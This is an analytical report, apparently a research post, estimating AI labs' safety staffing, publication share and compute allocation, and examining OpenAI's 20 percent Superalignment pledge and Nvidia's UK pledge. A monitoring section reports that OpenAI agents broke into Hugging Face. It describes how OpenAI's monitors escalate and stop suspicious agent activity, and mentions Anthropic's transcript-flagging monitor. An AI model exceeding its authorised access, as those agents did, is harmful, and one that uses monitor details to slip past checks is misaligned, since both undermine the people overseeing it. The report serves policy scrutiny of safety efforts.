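| Numerator | Denominator | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Technical safety FTEs at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, by McAleese's count (85) | all employees of Olson's four labs (11,000) | 0.8% |
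| Olson's full-time safety staff (373) | all employees of the four labs (11,000) | 3.4% |
| Technical safety FTEs, by McAleese's count (85) | research staff, if a fifth of employees do research (2,200) | 3.9% |
| All safety FTEs anywhere, technical and non-technical (1,104) | all employees of the four labs (11,000) | 10% |
| Olson's full-time safety staff (373) | research staff, if a fifth of employees do research (2,200) | 17% |
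| Olson's full-time safety staff (373) | research staff, if a tenth of employees do research (1,100) | 34% |

The first row makes the labs' safety effort look misleadingly small because it compares a narrow group of safety researchers with all staff. The last row has the opposite problem, because it compares a broad group of safety staff, some of whom probably aren't researchers, with researchers alone. The fourth row isn't a share, since most of the people in its numerator don't work for the four labs.

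The answer is about 3 or 4 percent if the definitions are equally broad or equally narrow on both sides. The two figures are this close partly by luck, because nobody outside the labs knows whether a fifth is the right fraction. If the fraction is a tenth, McAleese's count gives 7.7 percent.

### Safety's share of published research

Publications are easier to count than people, and they include work by university researchers, whom McAleese's list mostly leaves out. A 2026 project covered all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine-learning conferences. It used a language model to classify each paper from its title and abstract as AI safety, reliability and explanation, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities.

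| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

Safety's share of accepted papers rose about 25-fold in seven years. The level depends on which papers the model classified as safety, and that boundary is fuzzy. Of the 2,328 safety papers, 657 are about interpretability and 584 are about tricking models or making them harder to trick. Only 320, or 0.6 percent of all accepted papers, are about supervising, monitoring or controlling AI systems, testing them for dangerous abilities, or studying deception in them. If only this last group addresses catastrophic risk, the share of papers that do so has grown from almost nothing but is still very small.

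Relabelling may explain part of the increase. Once safety became a respectable topic, authors had more reason to mention it in their abstracts, which were the only text the model processed. But relabelling seems unlikely to account for most of an increase from nine papers to 999.

The denominator is also broad. Papers that aren't about safety may be about protein structures or the theory of optimisation, and few of them make the next frontier model more capable.

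A similar study of the labs, *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), covered 59 blog posts by OpenAI, 86 by Anthropic and 233 papers by Google DeepMind. The author used a language model to estimate from each title how likely the work was to be about safety, then fitted a trend for each company. Safety's share was rising at OpenAI and slightly at Google DeepMind, but falling at Anthropic. This surprised the author, since Anthropic has the strongest reputation for safety.

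One possible explanation for Anthropic's result is that the study missed many of the company's safety posts. A reader pointed out that these appear only on a separate website for alignment research, which the study didn't cover. The author also suggests that Anthropic's product teams may have begun to publish more.

A more general objection is that labs seldom publish research that would help a competitor build a better frontier model. They are much more willing to publish safety research, so safety makes up a larger share of their published research than of all their research. Suppose a lab produces 10 safety results and 90 capabilities results a year, and publishes 8 of the safety results and 9 of the capabilities results. Safety is then 47 percent of its published results but only 10 percent of its total results. If the lab instead publishes only 3 of the capabilities results, the published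 safety share rises to 73 percent without any change in the research.

The error is in the other direction at Google DeepMind, which also publishes a lot of science that has little to do with language models. That work lowers safety's share of its publications but doesn't speed up frontier AI. It is therefore hard to compare the labs by their publications, or even to tell whether safety's share is rising or falling at any one of them.

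Safety's share of papers at the conferences rose because the number of safety papers grew much faster than the total, which itself more than quadrupled between 2019 and 2025. Secrecy can't explain much of this trend. If labs had merely withheld their capabilities papers, the total would have fallen or grown slowly.

### Whether the ratio is rising

The ratio of safety research to other research at universities has almost certainly risen. Between 2022 and 2025, the number of safety papers at the three conferences grew more than 15-fold, while the total number of papers grew about 2.5-fold. McAleese's estimate of the technical workforce only doubled over the same period.

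These figures are consistent if most of the new authors work outside the organisations on McAleese's list. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a known safety organisation or funder. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose full text was available had one, or 16 percent. The search will have missed some links, but the field is evidently growing mostly through researchers whom McAleese doesn't count. The number of FTEs has probably grown much less than the number of papers, because a doctoral student may write one paper on safety and three on something else.

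The trend at the labs is less encouraging and much less certain. One reader of McAleese's analysis estimated from a chart that the capabilities workforce was growing by 30 to 40 percent a year. If technical safety grows by 21 percent, the ratio of safety to capabilities researchers would fall by 7 to 14 percent a year and halve in roughly five to ten years. But if counting hiring within existing organisations raises safety's growth rate to 35 percent, the ratio would hardly change. The uncertainty in both growth rates is larger than the difference between them.

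Total headcounts have grown far more quickly. In late 2023, The Information reported that Anthropic had grown from 85 to 300 employees in less than a year, and OpenAI from 375 to 770. By September 30, 2026, Anthropic had about 5,300, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to reach 8,000 by the end of 2026, nearly double its size in March.

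Anthropic would have needed about 18 times as many safety staff in September 2026 as in late 2023 to keep the same share of its staff on safety. OpenAI would need almost 400 safety staff by the end of 2026, if Olson's figure of 200 is right. Neither company has to hire that many to keep safety research growing as fast as capabilities research, because so much of the hiring is in sales. A fall in safety's share of total staff would therefore be weak evidence that safety research was falling behind capabilities research.

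Job advertisements could show the trend more directly. The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, which runs a job board covering problems such as AI risk, wrote in *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* that over about a year it had seen fewer safety-relevant openings at OpenAI and more at Google DeepMind. Its staff choose which jobs to list, so their standards affect the result. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* offers a daily archive of Anthropic's and OpenAI's openings, and a separate database with the companies' staff numbers. The overview doesn't divide either into safety and capabilities, but a researcher could sort the archived openings using one fixed definition and track the monthly ratio.

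The labs could settle this question by reporting each year how many people do safety research and how many do capabilities research, using the same counting method every time. But headcounts will become less informative as AI agents do more of the work.

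## How much compute goes to safety

Companies publish very little about how they divide compute between safety and capabilities research. The most direct figure is Anthropic's September 2026 estimate that safety work used about 6 percent of its AI R&D compute between July 13 and July 20.

### Anthropic's week in July

AI R&D compute excludes the chips that serve customers. If all the R&D compute not used for safety went to capabilities research, Anthropic used about 16 times as much compute on capabilities as on safety that week.

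To measure how much of its compute goes to safety, a company has to label the jobs on its chips as safety or something else. Some jobs are hard to label, such as training on human feedback, or testing a new model's hacking ability when the company must finish the test before release. The company also has to decide how to count the compute used to train the models that safety researchers study. Training a model may take far more compute than all the safety experiments on it, and would normally count as capabilities research even though the experiments depend on it.

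These choices matter a lot when the share is small. If the right label is unclear for jobs that use 3 percent of R&D compute, relabelling them could lower Anthropic's figure to 3 percent or raise it to 9 percent. The estimate is also Anthropic's own, because the company dropped the part of METR's assessment that would have examined the split. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators working inside the company monitor measurements like this one.

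A lab's compute split in one week is weak evidence about its split over a year, because large training runs start and stop. Suppose a lab uses 6 units of compute on safety every week and an average of 94 on capabilities. If a large run raises capabilities compute to 140 units, safety's share falls from 6 percent to about 4 percent. In a quiet week with 60 units for capabilities, it rises to about 9 percent, even though the safety researchers have done the same amount of work.

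Compute use can also change quickly. OpenAI temporarily shifted Astra compute to safety and security work starting on July 20, the day Anthropic's measurement ended, so a similar measurement at OpenAI could have given quite different results in early July than in early August.

EconoTimes reports that AI-driven research and development used about 12 percent of Anthropic's AI R&D compute in the same week. This figure is based on who does the work, while the 6 percent is based on the work's purpose. Agents can do safety research, so adding the two figures could count some compute twice. If the agents had split their compute between safety and other work as the whole company did, safety research by AI would have used only 0.7 percent of R&D compute.

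The 12 percent also differs from the estimate that Claude was leading 26 percent of Anthropic's AI R&D work by August. According to IT之家, Anthropic produced that estimate by collecting about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorting them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then studied how much of each kind of work AI did, and a separate Claude model graded the level of automation. This method measures tasks, and a task that takes a person a week may use very little compute.

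If the 12 percent covers only the chips that run the agents, it is far below the 55 percent that Greenblatt's formula recommends for a lab where AI does all the research. If it also covers the experiments that agents start, AI-led work probably uses less compute than other work, perhaps because people still direct the largest training runs. In its September report, Anthropic discussed limiting the share of compute available to AI research agents as one way to control the pace of AI development. Anyone setting such a limit would need to specify whether it covers only the chips that run the agents or also the experiments they start.

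### Research and customers

To turn a share of R&D compute into a share of all compute, we need to know how much of the total goes to R&D. Epoch AI estimates this for Anthropic in 2025, using reporting by The Information. Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on R&D compute. It had revenue of about $4.5 billion and a gross margin of 40 percent, so the direct cost of serving customers was 60 percent of revenue, or about $2.7 billion. If all of that was compute, R&D took about 60 percent of compute spending and serving customers took the other 40 percent.

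These figures come from the company's projections near the end of the year. They add up to $6.8 billion, the same amount that Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives for Anthropic's 2025 cloud spending. The cloud figure also comes from The Information, so the match isn't independent confirmation.

Gan writes that at least 73 percent of Anthropic's compute spending for 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. He cites Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on October 26. US law requires this document before a company sells shares to the public.

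According to Gan's list of sources, serving paying customers accounts for at most 27 to 38 percent of compute spending. The 73 percent figure is what remains after subtracting the lower limit. Subtracting the higher one leaves at least 62 percent. Gan can give only an upper limit probably because a company's cost of serving customers usually includes things other than chips, such as payment processing and support.

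The difference matters for Gan's argument. In his model, once capabilities research uses more than 64 percent of a lab's compute, it is the cheaper source of extra safety compute, even if customers could use all the compute that capabilities research will eventually free up. Anthropic is above that threshold at 73 percent but below it at 62. Besides capabilities research, the compute that doesn't serve paying customers includes safety research, free users, the company's own everyday use of Claude, and idle chips. Gan's conclusion may still be right for Anthropic, since both percentages are minimums, but the accounts don't establish it.

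According to the investment research firm Sacra, Anthropic spent $9.86 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 and took in 1.72 times that amount in revenue. If Gan's range holds for that quarter, serving paying customers cost at most $2.7 billion to $3.7 billion, or 16 to 22 cents per dollar of revenue, compared with 60 cents in 2025. A fall this large would explain how customers' share of compute spending could shrink while revenue grew so quickly. More efficient models and chips could account for much of the fall.

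Spending is also an imperfect measure of compute. Sacra reports that Anthropic blamed a fall in its profit margin mainly on $5 billion of expensive short-term compute. A dollar of such compute buys fewer GPU-hours than a dollar spent under a long contract. Whichever activity used most of it, serving customers or research, therefore received a smaller share of the GPU-hours than of the spending.

### Safety's share of all compute

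With these figures, safety's share of all compute is 6 percent of R&D's share.

| Source of the assumption | R&D share of all compute | Safety share of all compute |
|---|---|---|
| Gan's model | 55% | 3.3% |
| Epoch AI's figures for 2025 | 60% | 3.6% |
| Gan's higher limit for paying customers in 2026 | 62% | 3.7% |
| Gan's lower limit for paying customers in 2026 | 73% | 4.4% |

The table assumes that the week in July was typical and that a GPU-hour costs the same whatever it is used for. The last two rows also assume that all compute not used to serve paying customers is R&D. If free users, internal use and idle chips accounted for 10 of the 73 percentage points, safety's share of all compute would be 3.8 percent instead of 4.4 percent.

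A reasonable estimate for Anthropic is therefore about 4 percent, or roughly $400 million of the third quarter's spending. Labelling borderline jobs differently might change this estimate more than the choice among these assumptions does.

Gan's model starts with safety at 5 percent of all compute, which is a little high by this estimate. Safety's 6 percent of Anthropic's R&D compute would equal 5 percent of the company's total only if R&D used 83 percent of that total. The gap is larger within R&D, where the lab in Gan's model gives safety 9 percent of compute rather than 6.

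The compute share is also well below what the staff counts suggest. If a fifth of employees at the four labs in Olson's count do research, her safety staff are equal to about 17 percent of the researchers. If Anthropic had the same proportion, each of its safety researchers would be using about a third as much compute as other researchers. That could be because safety research needs less compute, as Anthropic believes, or because the company gives its safety teams less than they could use. To tell which, outsiders would need to know how often safety teams ask for chips and don't get them.

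### The cost of monitoring

Some safety compute goes to monitoring models rather than to research. OpenAI expanded the monitoring of its own models in August 2026, after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the compute needed for monitoring at roughly 20 percent "of the inference compute being monitored".

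The system uses small detectors to examine a model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word). They pass anything suspicious to larger AI systems, which check the model's actions and reasoning for signs of data theft, unauthorised access or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If staff can't rule out an apparent serious security violation within another 30 minutes, they should stop the activity.

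If running a model in a test takes 1,000 GPU-hours, monitoring adds about 200, which is a sixth of the combined 1,200. OpenAI requires this monitoring when models at least as capable as its Sol model use tools in reinforcement learning or tests, and whenever the more capable Astra uses tools. The total excludes other inference and the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from text.

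The 20 percent overhead is therefore a much smaller share of OpenAI's total compute. If monitored inference used 10 percent of a lab's compute, monitoring would add 2 percent to the total; at 30 percent, it would add 6 percent. OpenAI gave no figure for how much inference it monitors, and said the overhead varies substantially between workloads. A spokesperson said the overhead reflects internal research, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, so it doesn't apply to everything customers do with ChatGPT.

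The figure also doesn't measure the share of research that goes to safety. Monitoring grows with the work it covers, so a lab that doubled its reinforcement learning would roughly double its monitoring compute without learning anything new about alignment. If researchers invented a monitor that caught just as much with half the compute, the percentage would fall even though safety had improved. The figure is also unrelated to OpenAI's 2023 pledge to give alignment research 20 percent of the compute it had secured at the time.

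Neither kind of percentage reflects the delays that OpenAI accepted that summer. For two weeks it stopped reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release, and in mid-August its largest planned run was still on hold. Such delays can give safety researchers more time without giving them more compute.

Anthropic has large monitoring systems too. IT之家 reports that one of them examines agents' finished work and flags around 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, with only about 50 reaching human reviewers. Most of the cost of running such a safeguard is probably compute, so a company that counted it as safety work could report a much higher safety share than one that didn't.

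Dean and Larsen's proposal for audits includes a hypothetical disclosure that separates safeguards from safety research. Safeguards get 4 percent of all compute, safety research gets 4 percent and capabilities research gets 64 percent. A company with this split could accurately report that safety research got 4 percent of its compute or 6 percent of its R&D compute, or that safety as a whole got 8 percent of its compute. The 6 percent happens to match Anthropic's figure.

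### What the other companies disclose

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI don't appear to have published any figure comparable to Anthropic's 6 percent. For most of them, even the figure for total compute is an outside estimate. Epoch AI estimates how much compute these four companies and Anthropic use, but its totals combine research, training and inference.

OpenAI discloses more about its total compute than the others. According to Epoch AI's documentation, OpenAI has reported that its data centre capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and an estimated 1.9 at the end of 2025. From this, Epoch AI calculates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, with a plausible range of 1.25 to 2.2 million.

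According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, the journalist Ed Zitron made OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 public, and the Financial Times verified them. The accounts show costs of $34 billion. OpenAI paid close to half of that to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute, but we can't tell from a payment to a cloud company whether the chips were used to train models, serve customers or test safety methods.

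Totals for OpenAI and Anthropic aren't quite comparable either. Microsoft, Amazon and Google sell access to the two companies' models on their cloud services. Anthropic pays for the compute behind such sales of Claude, which was roughly 10 percent of its total in 2025, so Epoch AI includes it. OpenAI didn't pay for the compute Microsoft used to serve OpenAI's models to its cloud customers, and Epoch AI leaves it out, although it may have been as much as a quarter the size of OpenAI's own fleet. If OpenAI used 4 percent of its own fleet for safety, adding Microsoft's chips to the total could lower the share to 3.2 percent. One reason to leave them out is that OpenAI may not be able to move those chips to research.

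Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab get their compute from parent companies that also use AI for tasks such as choosing advertisements. Epoch AI tries to exclude that use, but it isn't sure how much of Google DeepMind's compute and research supports Google's ordinary business. If Google DeepMind published the share of its compute that goes to safety, readers would need to know whether the total included work such as search or weather prediction. Including that work would make the share look smaller without any change in how Google DeepMind develops frontier models.

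xAI is now part of SpaceX, which uses its data centres for its own models but also rents them out. Willison (2026) quotes SpaceX's securities filing, in which Anthropic agrees to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for capacity at the Colossus data centres, where xAI was also training its Grok 5 model. A share of all the chips at Colossus would therefore mix two competing labs. Epoch AI assigns rented chips to the company that uses them, which is the right method for measuring research.

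Companies have some excuse for not publishing a safety share, since it is difficult to define, but they have less excuse for withholding simpler numbers. *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* (Ritchie, 2026) argues that companies could immediately publish how much compute they used to train each of their models. They know this number, and reporting it doesn't require deciding which experiments count as safety. It wouldn't reveal the split between safety and capabilities, but together with a company's total compute, it would show how much of that total went into a few large training runs.

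### Compute for outside researchers

Researchers outside the labs have far less compute. The Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind much of *Safetywashing*, offers safety researchers free use of a cluster that opened in 2023 with 256 of Nvidia's older A100 chips. That is equivalent to about 80 H100s by Epoch AI's method, which compares chips by advertised speed.

Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had the equivalent of more than a million H100s at the end of 2025. If it used 4 percent of them for safety, that was around 40,000, or 500 times as many as the cluster had when it opened. Olson's count implies that Anthropic and Google DeepMind together had about 170 safety staff in early 2026. Even if all of them had worked at Anthropic, each would have had the equivalent of more than 200 H100s, so the average safety employee there probably had more compute than the whole cluster.

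This comparison uses figures from different years, but the gap is too large for that to matter much. It also leaves out the compute that outside researchers get by using university machines or renting chips with grant money. According to Epoch AI, an H100 on a one-year rental cost a little over $2 an hour in 2024. At $2.20, a $100,000 grant pays for about 45,000 GPU-hours. That would run around 60 H100s for a month, or Anthropic's safety work for little more than an hour.

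Chips are available for now, but researchers outside the top AI labs mainly lack the money to rent more of them. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers together probably used less than half. Epoch AI considers it possible that the top labs will use a much larger share within a few years, which may make the remaining compute more expensive.

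A small cluster is enough for theoretical work and for experiments on small models. Checking whether a method also works on a frontier model may take thousands of chips, and it requires access to the model's internal workings. A lab that wanted outsiders to do this research would have to provide both.

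## Pledges of a fixed share and how they were kept

A company can promise to give safety research a certain share of its compute. OpenAI made the best-known such promise in July 2023, and ten months later it disbanded the team at the centre of it. People still disagree about whether OpenAI broke the promise, partly because nobody outside the company knows how much compute it promised.

### The Superalignment team

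In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI pledged to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to working out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It announced a new team for this work, led by Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist and co-founder, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The team aimed to solve the core technical problems in four years.

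The plan needed a lot of compute. The team wanted to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, check that it was trustworthy, and then run it on a huge number of chips to work on aligning stronger systems. The checks would include deliberately training misaligned models to see whether the team's methods caught them. Leike seemed pleased with the offer. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023) quotes him saying that "20% of compute is not a small amount".

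The team apparently never got close to that amount. In May 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cited about six people familiar with the team's work. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute in between. The sources said the team's budget was far below 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and the company's leaders routinely refused its requests for more. The team published a paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage had blocked its more ambitious ideas.

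Most of the sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023. Sutskever, then on OpenAI's board, had voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman returned within days, after the staff rebelled, and Sutskever never came back to work. The team lost the only member with enough influence to secure its chips. But one source said the team had been short of compute from the beginning.

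Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024. Leike explained publicly that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about the company's core priorities, and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" (CNN, 2024). OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other jobs. It said it was spreading the team's work across the company, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024).

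Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some may have been bitter about how things ended. But Leike described the shortage under his own name, and OpenAI didn't answer Kahn's questions, so it gave no figure to contradict the sources. The refused requests show that this team's low share didn't come from a lack of demand for chips. Other labs may treat their safety teams differently.

More people left over the following months. In *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at the company, said that only about 16 of roughly 30 people working on AGI safety were still there in August. He added that some of them had moved to teams where they could continue similar projects.

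### OpenAI's later account of the promise

In a letter dated July 22, 2024, five U.S. senators asked Altman whether OpenAI would honour the promise and what it was doing to keep it. If OpenAI didn't plan to honour it, they asked what percentage of its compute it was giving to safety research.

OpenAI replied at the end of the month that it would continue to uphold the commitment, NDTV reported. It described the commitment as giving safety work across the company at least 20 percent of the compute it "had secured", and said it had never intended this for one team alone. Altman wrote the same on social media. Neither his statement nor the reply's passage about the pledge included a figure for the compute that safety work had received so far.

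One critic accused OpenAI of rewriting the promise. OpenAI had introduced the team and the 20 percent of compute in the same sentence early in the announcement, and as far as the critic knew, everyone had understood the compute to be for that team. The critic later corrected this, saying the compute was for the problem of aligning superintelligence, whichever team worked on it.

The corrected version fits the text of the announcement better. OpenAI called the team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many teams to contribute, which supports its position on who could use the compute. It has a weak case for widening the purpose to safety in general, because it described the new team's work as an addition to its existing efforts to make current models such as ChatGPT safer and to deal with misuse, bias and other harms. If OpenAI now counts those efforts towards the 20 percent, it is counting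 work that the original promise treated as separate.

Suppose OpenAI used 2 percent of the compute on which the promise was based to align superintelligence, and 18 percent for filters, release tests and other protection for current products. It would meet the 2024 version of the promise in full but provide only a tenth of the compute promised in the 2023 version.

A change in OpenAI's approach to safety may explain the wider wording. After Leike left, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, emphasized testing the models under development much more than theories about how to make future ones safe. They might sincerely have regarded such tests as the best preparation for superintelligence, but anyone who relied on the 2023 announcement would have expected a different kind of research.

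The four years run until July 2027, so OpenAI could in theory still deliver the compute. But it failed to give the team the support that most readers of the announcement expected. Whether it breaks the literal promise depends on what the wording meant and on figures that OpenAI doesn't appear to have published.

### What 20 percent could have meant

Readers disagreed from the start about what the 20 percent was a share of. The Center for AI Safety told its newsletter subscribers that the team had 20 percent of OpenAI's compute, without giving a date. The South China Morning Post described it as a share of the compute that OpenAI "has secured over the next four years". As recently as 2026, The Next Web described the promise as 20 percent of the company's compute.

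OpenAI promised a share of the compute it had secured by July 2023, which would be much less than the same share of its later compute if its supply grew quickly. "Secured" is unclear, because a company can sign a contract for chips years before they arrive. One reader took the phrase to cover nearly all the compute OpenAI would have over the four years of the pledge, except any it hadn't yet planned for.

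The schedule was no clearer. According to one of Kahn's sources, the team never learned whether it would get 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or perhaps 1 or 2 percent for three years and most of the total in the fourth. (The 1 or 2 percent was an example of a possible schedule, not a measurement of what the team received.)

If a company promises a share p of its current compute and its total compute grows by a factor of g each year, the promised amount is p/gᵗ of the total after t years. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) estimated that investment in training the leading models was tripling every year. OpenAI's data centre capacity also roughly tripled in both 2024 and 2025. With g = 3, total compute is 27 times as large after three years, so 20 percent of the original total is 0.7 percent of the new one.

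The table shows how much compute safety work would get under four readings of the promise if the fleet stayed the same size within each year and tripled at the end of it.

| Reading of the promise | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | All four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the current fleet | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 20% of the July 2023 fleet, every year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% | 2% |
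| 5% of the July 2023 fleet, every year | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| 1% of the July 2023 fleet for three years, then 17% | 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.5% |

The most generous reading of the pledge gives safety 40 times as much compute as the least generous ones. The gap is smaller if the fleet grows more slowly, but the pledged share still shrinks quickly. If the fleet only doubles each year, 20 percent of the original fleet is 2.5 percent of the fleet three years later.

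Growth also makes a promise of this kind easy to put off. Under the 5 percent reading, OpenAI promised safety a total of one fifth of a year's use of its 2023 fleet. If it had delivered nothing for three years, it could keep the whole promise in the fourth by giving safety 20 percent of its chips for about two weeks.

The team had good reason to save compute for later, because it first had to build its automated researcher and would need the most chips when it was ready to run many copies. OpenAI now aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, after the four years have ended. But a pledge based on the 2023 fleet is poorly suited to saving compute for later, because it shrinks as a share of the company's compute while the share the team needs grows.

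A fixed set of chips becomes more useful as methods improve. Bengio and Hinton's paper puts the efficiency gain in training algorithms at 2.5-fold a year, so by 2026 the same chips could train a model that would have needed about 16 times as much compute in 2023. That helps safety researchers who can learn what they need from models of a fixed ability. It helps much less if they have to study the newest models, and capabilities researchers benefit from the better algorithms too.

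### The call for a third of AI R&D budgets

Three days after Leike explained his resignation, the journal Science published the final version of Bengio and Hinton's paper. Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors, including the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, called on major technology companies and public funders to commit a much larger share, at least a third of their AI R&D budgets, to safety and ethical use.

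Bengio and colleagues were making a demand about budgets they didn't control, so a company that ignores it breaks no promise. OpenAI, by contrast, controlled the compute it pledged, and people could hold the company to its word. People making a demand also have nothing to lose by naming a high, simple figure, while a company making a pledge has a reason to keep the wording loose.

They argued that society was putting vast resources into making AI more powerful and far less into making it safe, and cited an estimate that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications were about safety. Companies can improve capabilities by training bigger models with more compute, but they thought many safety problems would not be solved this way or disappear as systems improved. They thought more research might achieve a lot because few people had worked on these problems, and that preparing too late would be far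 worse than preparing too early.

These are good reasons for a large increase, but they don't show that the share should be a third, and the paper includes no calculation that does. The paper describes a third as comparable to spending on capabilities, but if the other two thirds all went to capabilities, safety would still get only half as much. The publication figure is also out of date. Safety's share of papers at three leading conferences has since risen to about 8 percent, although that is weak evidence about company budgets.

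Anthropic estimated that safety received 6 percent of its AI R&D compute in one week of July 2026. For a lab starting from that share, the requested increase to a third would multiply safety compute by 5.6 and cut capabilities compute by 29 percent. If the elasticity of research speed with respect to compute is 1/2 for both, safety research would become 2.4 times as fast and capabilities research 16 percent slower, so the ratio of their rates would rise 2.8-fold.

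The comparison isn't exact, because the demand is about money and covers more than most definitions of safety research do. It includes work on honesty, robustness and interpretability, tests for dangerous abilities, defences against misuse, and ways to reduce bias. A lab may already spend much more than 6 percent on all of this combined.

However, a lab probably couldn't reach a third just by reassigning people. Suppose compute makes up 80 percent of its R&D budget and salaries the other 20 percent. If the lab moved every researcher to safety but kept safety's share of compute at 6 percent, it would spend only about 25 percent of the budget on safety.

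### Nvidia's pledge to British researchers

A company can also promise a fixed amount instead of a share. In October 2026 the chip maker Nvidia pledged $250 million over five years for research in Britain on the safety and security of AI agents. According to *Nvidia commits $250M of compute to UK AI safety research* (Dina, 2026), researchers will get access to compute worth $50 million a year, but no cash. Some will go to groups at Oxford, University College London and Imperial College London, and most to other safety researchers in the country.

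$50 million could make a real difference to researchers outside the labs. At the 2024 rental price of about $2.20 an hour, it would rent around 2,600 H100 chips for a year, more than 30 times the capacity of the cluster that the Center for AI Safety opened to outside researchers in 2023. It is still a small sum for a frontier lab. If Anthropic spends about $400 million a quarter on compute for safety, $50 million would cover less than two weeks of that spending.

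How much compute the researchers get will depend on the price. Dina points out that the $250 million figure is Nvidia's own valuation of its donation, and that Nvidia had not yet chosen the cloud providers or agreed on commercial terms. If the providers charged $4 an hour instead of $2.20, the same $50 million would pay for about 1,400 chips. The pledge may also cost Nvidia less than its stated value, because it funds access to compute that Nvidia's partners sell and that runs on Nvidia's chips.

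A pledge of a fixed dollar amount shrinks somewhat more slowly, as a share of total compute, than a pledge of a fixed set of chips. Bengio and colleagues estimated that chips were becoming 1.4 times as cost-effective each year. If this continued and rental prices fell to match, $50 million would buy 3.8 times as much compute in the fifth year as in the first. But if the frontier labs' compute keeps tripling every year, it will grow 81-fold over the same period.

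*Nvidia’s $250m UK AI bet sparks warning over 'foreign dependence'* (Koopman, 2026) reports a different concern. Indranil Bandyopadhyay, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, warned that people who work mainly with one company's tools may design safety tests that suit those tools. This concern is reasonable because the planned research uses Nvidia's own software for running AI agents. Bandyopadhyay recommended that the government insist on open publication and connect the work to Britain's own programme for testing AI.

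One practical advantage of Nvidia's pledge over OpenAI's is that the intended recipients of the compute work at universities and other outside organisations, so they can say publicly if it doesn't arrive. The Superalignment team worked for OpenAI itself. Kahn's sources asked to remain anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in OpenAI, which required departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it. Altman said the company had never taken back anyone's shares under these agreements, and it later promised not to enforce most of them. But while they were in force, they would have discouraged the people who knew most about the pledge from talking about it.

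### Writing a promise that outsiders can check

OpenAI could have avoided most of the confusion with a few more sentences. For example, it could have said that in every quarter until June 2027, at least 20 percent of the GPU-hours it used for AI R&D would go to research on aligning systems smarter than people, and that testing and protecting current products would not count. It could have added that an outside organisation would inspect the records and publish the result each quarter, along with the number of requests for safety compute that OpenAI had refused.

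With this wording, the promised compute grows with the fleet, and a company can't put off the work until the last year. The number of refusals would show whether safety teams were short of compute even if the company met its target. A company might reasonably want flexibility, for example to save compute for a large experiment, and could get it by using a yearly average and announcing the schedule in advance.

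The best argument for a fixed share is that it protects safety research from internal politics. The Superalignment team had to compete for chips every quarter, and Kahn's sources thought it became much less able to do so when it lost Sutskever. A firm rule would have given the team compute whether or not it had a powerful ally. A share of the company's current chips also lets safety compute grow with the company.

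A pledge of a fixed share gives a lab an incentive to relabel existing work as safety. Suppose a lab has 100 units of R&D compute, of which 6 clearly go to safety, 80 clearly go to capabilities, and 14 go to jobs that could count as either, such as training on human feedback. If the lab has pledged 20 percent, it can count all 14 borderline units as safety and say it has kept the pledge without reallocating any compute. To reach 20 percent without relabelling, it would have to move 14 units to safety, about 15 percent of the 94 it uses for everything else.

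A lab can also raise safety's share by shrinking the total. If it reclassifies 40 of its 80 units of capabilities research as product development and excludes them from R&D, the share rises from 6 to 10 percent. An agreed list of what counts would prevent the most obvious tricks, as long as the lab published it before making the promise and applied it to the total as well as to safety.

No list can ensure that the research is good. A safety team that has to use up its compute by the end of the quarter might run a huge experiment that teaches it little. If the company measured the team's success by GPU-hours used, the team would have no reason to find a method that needs less compute.

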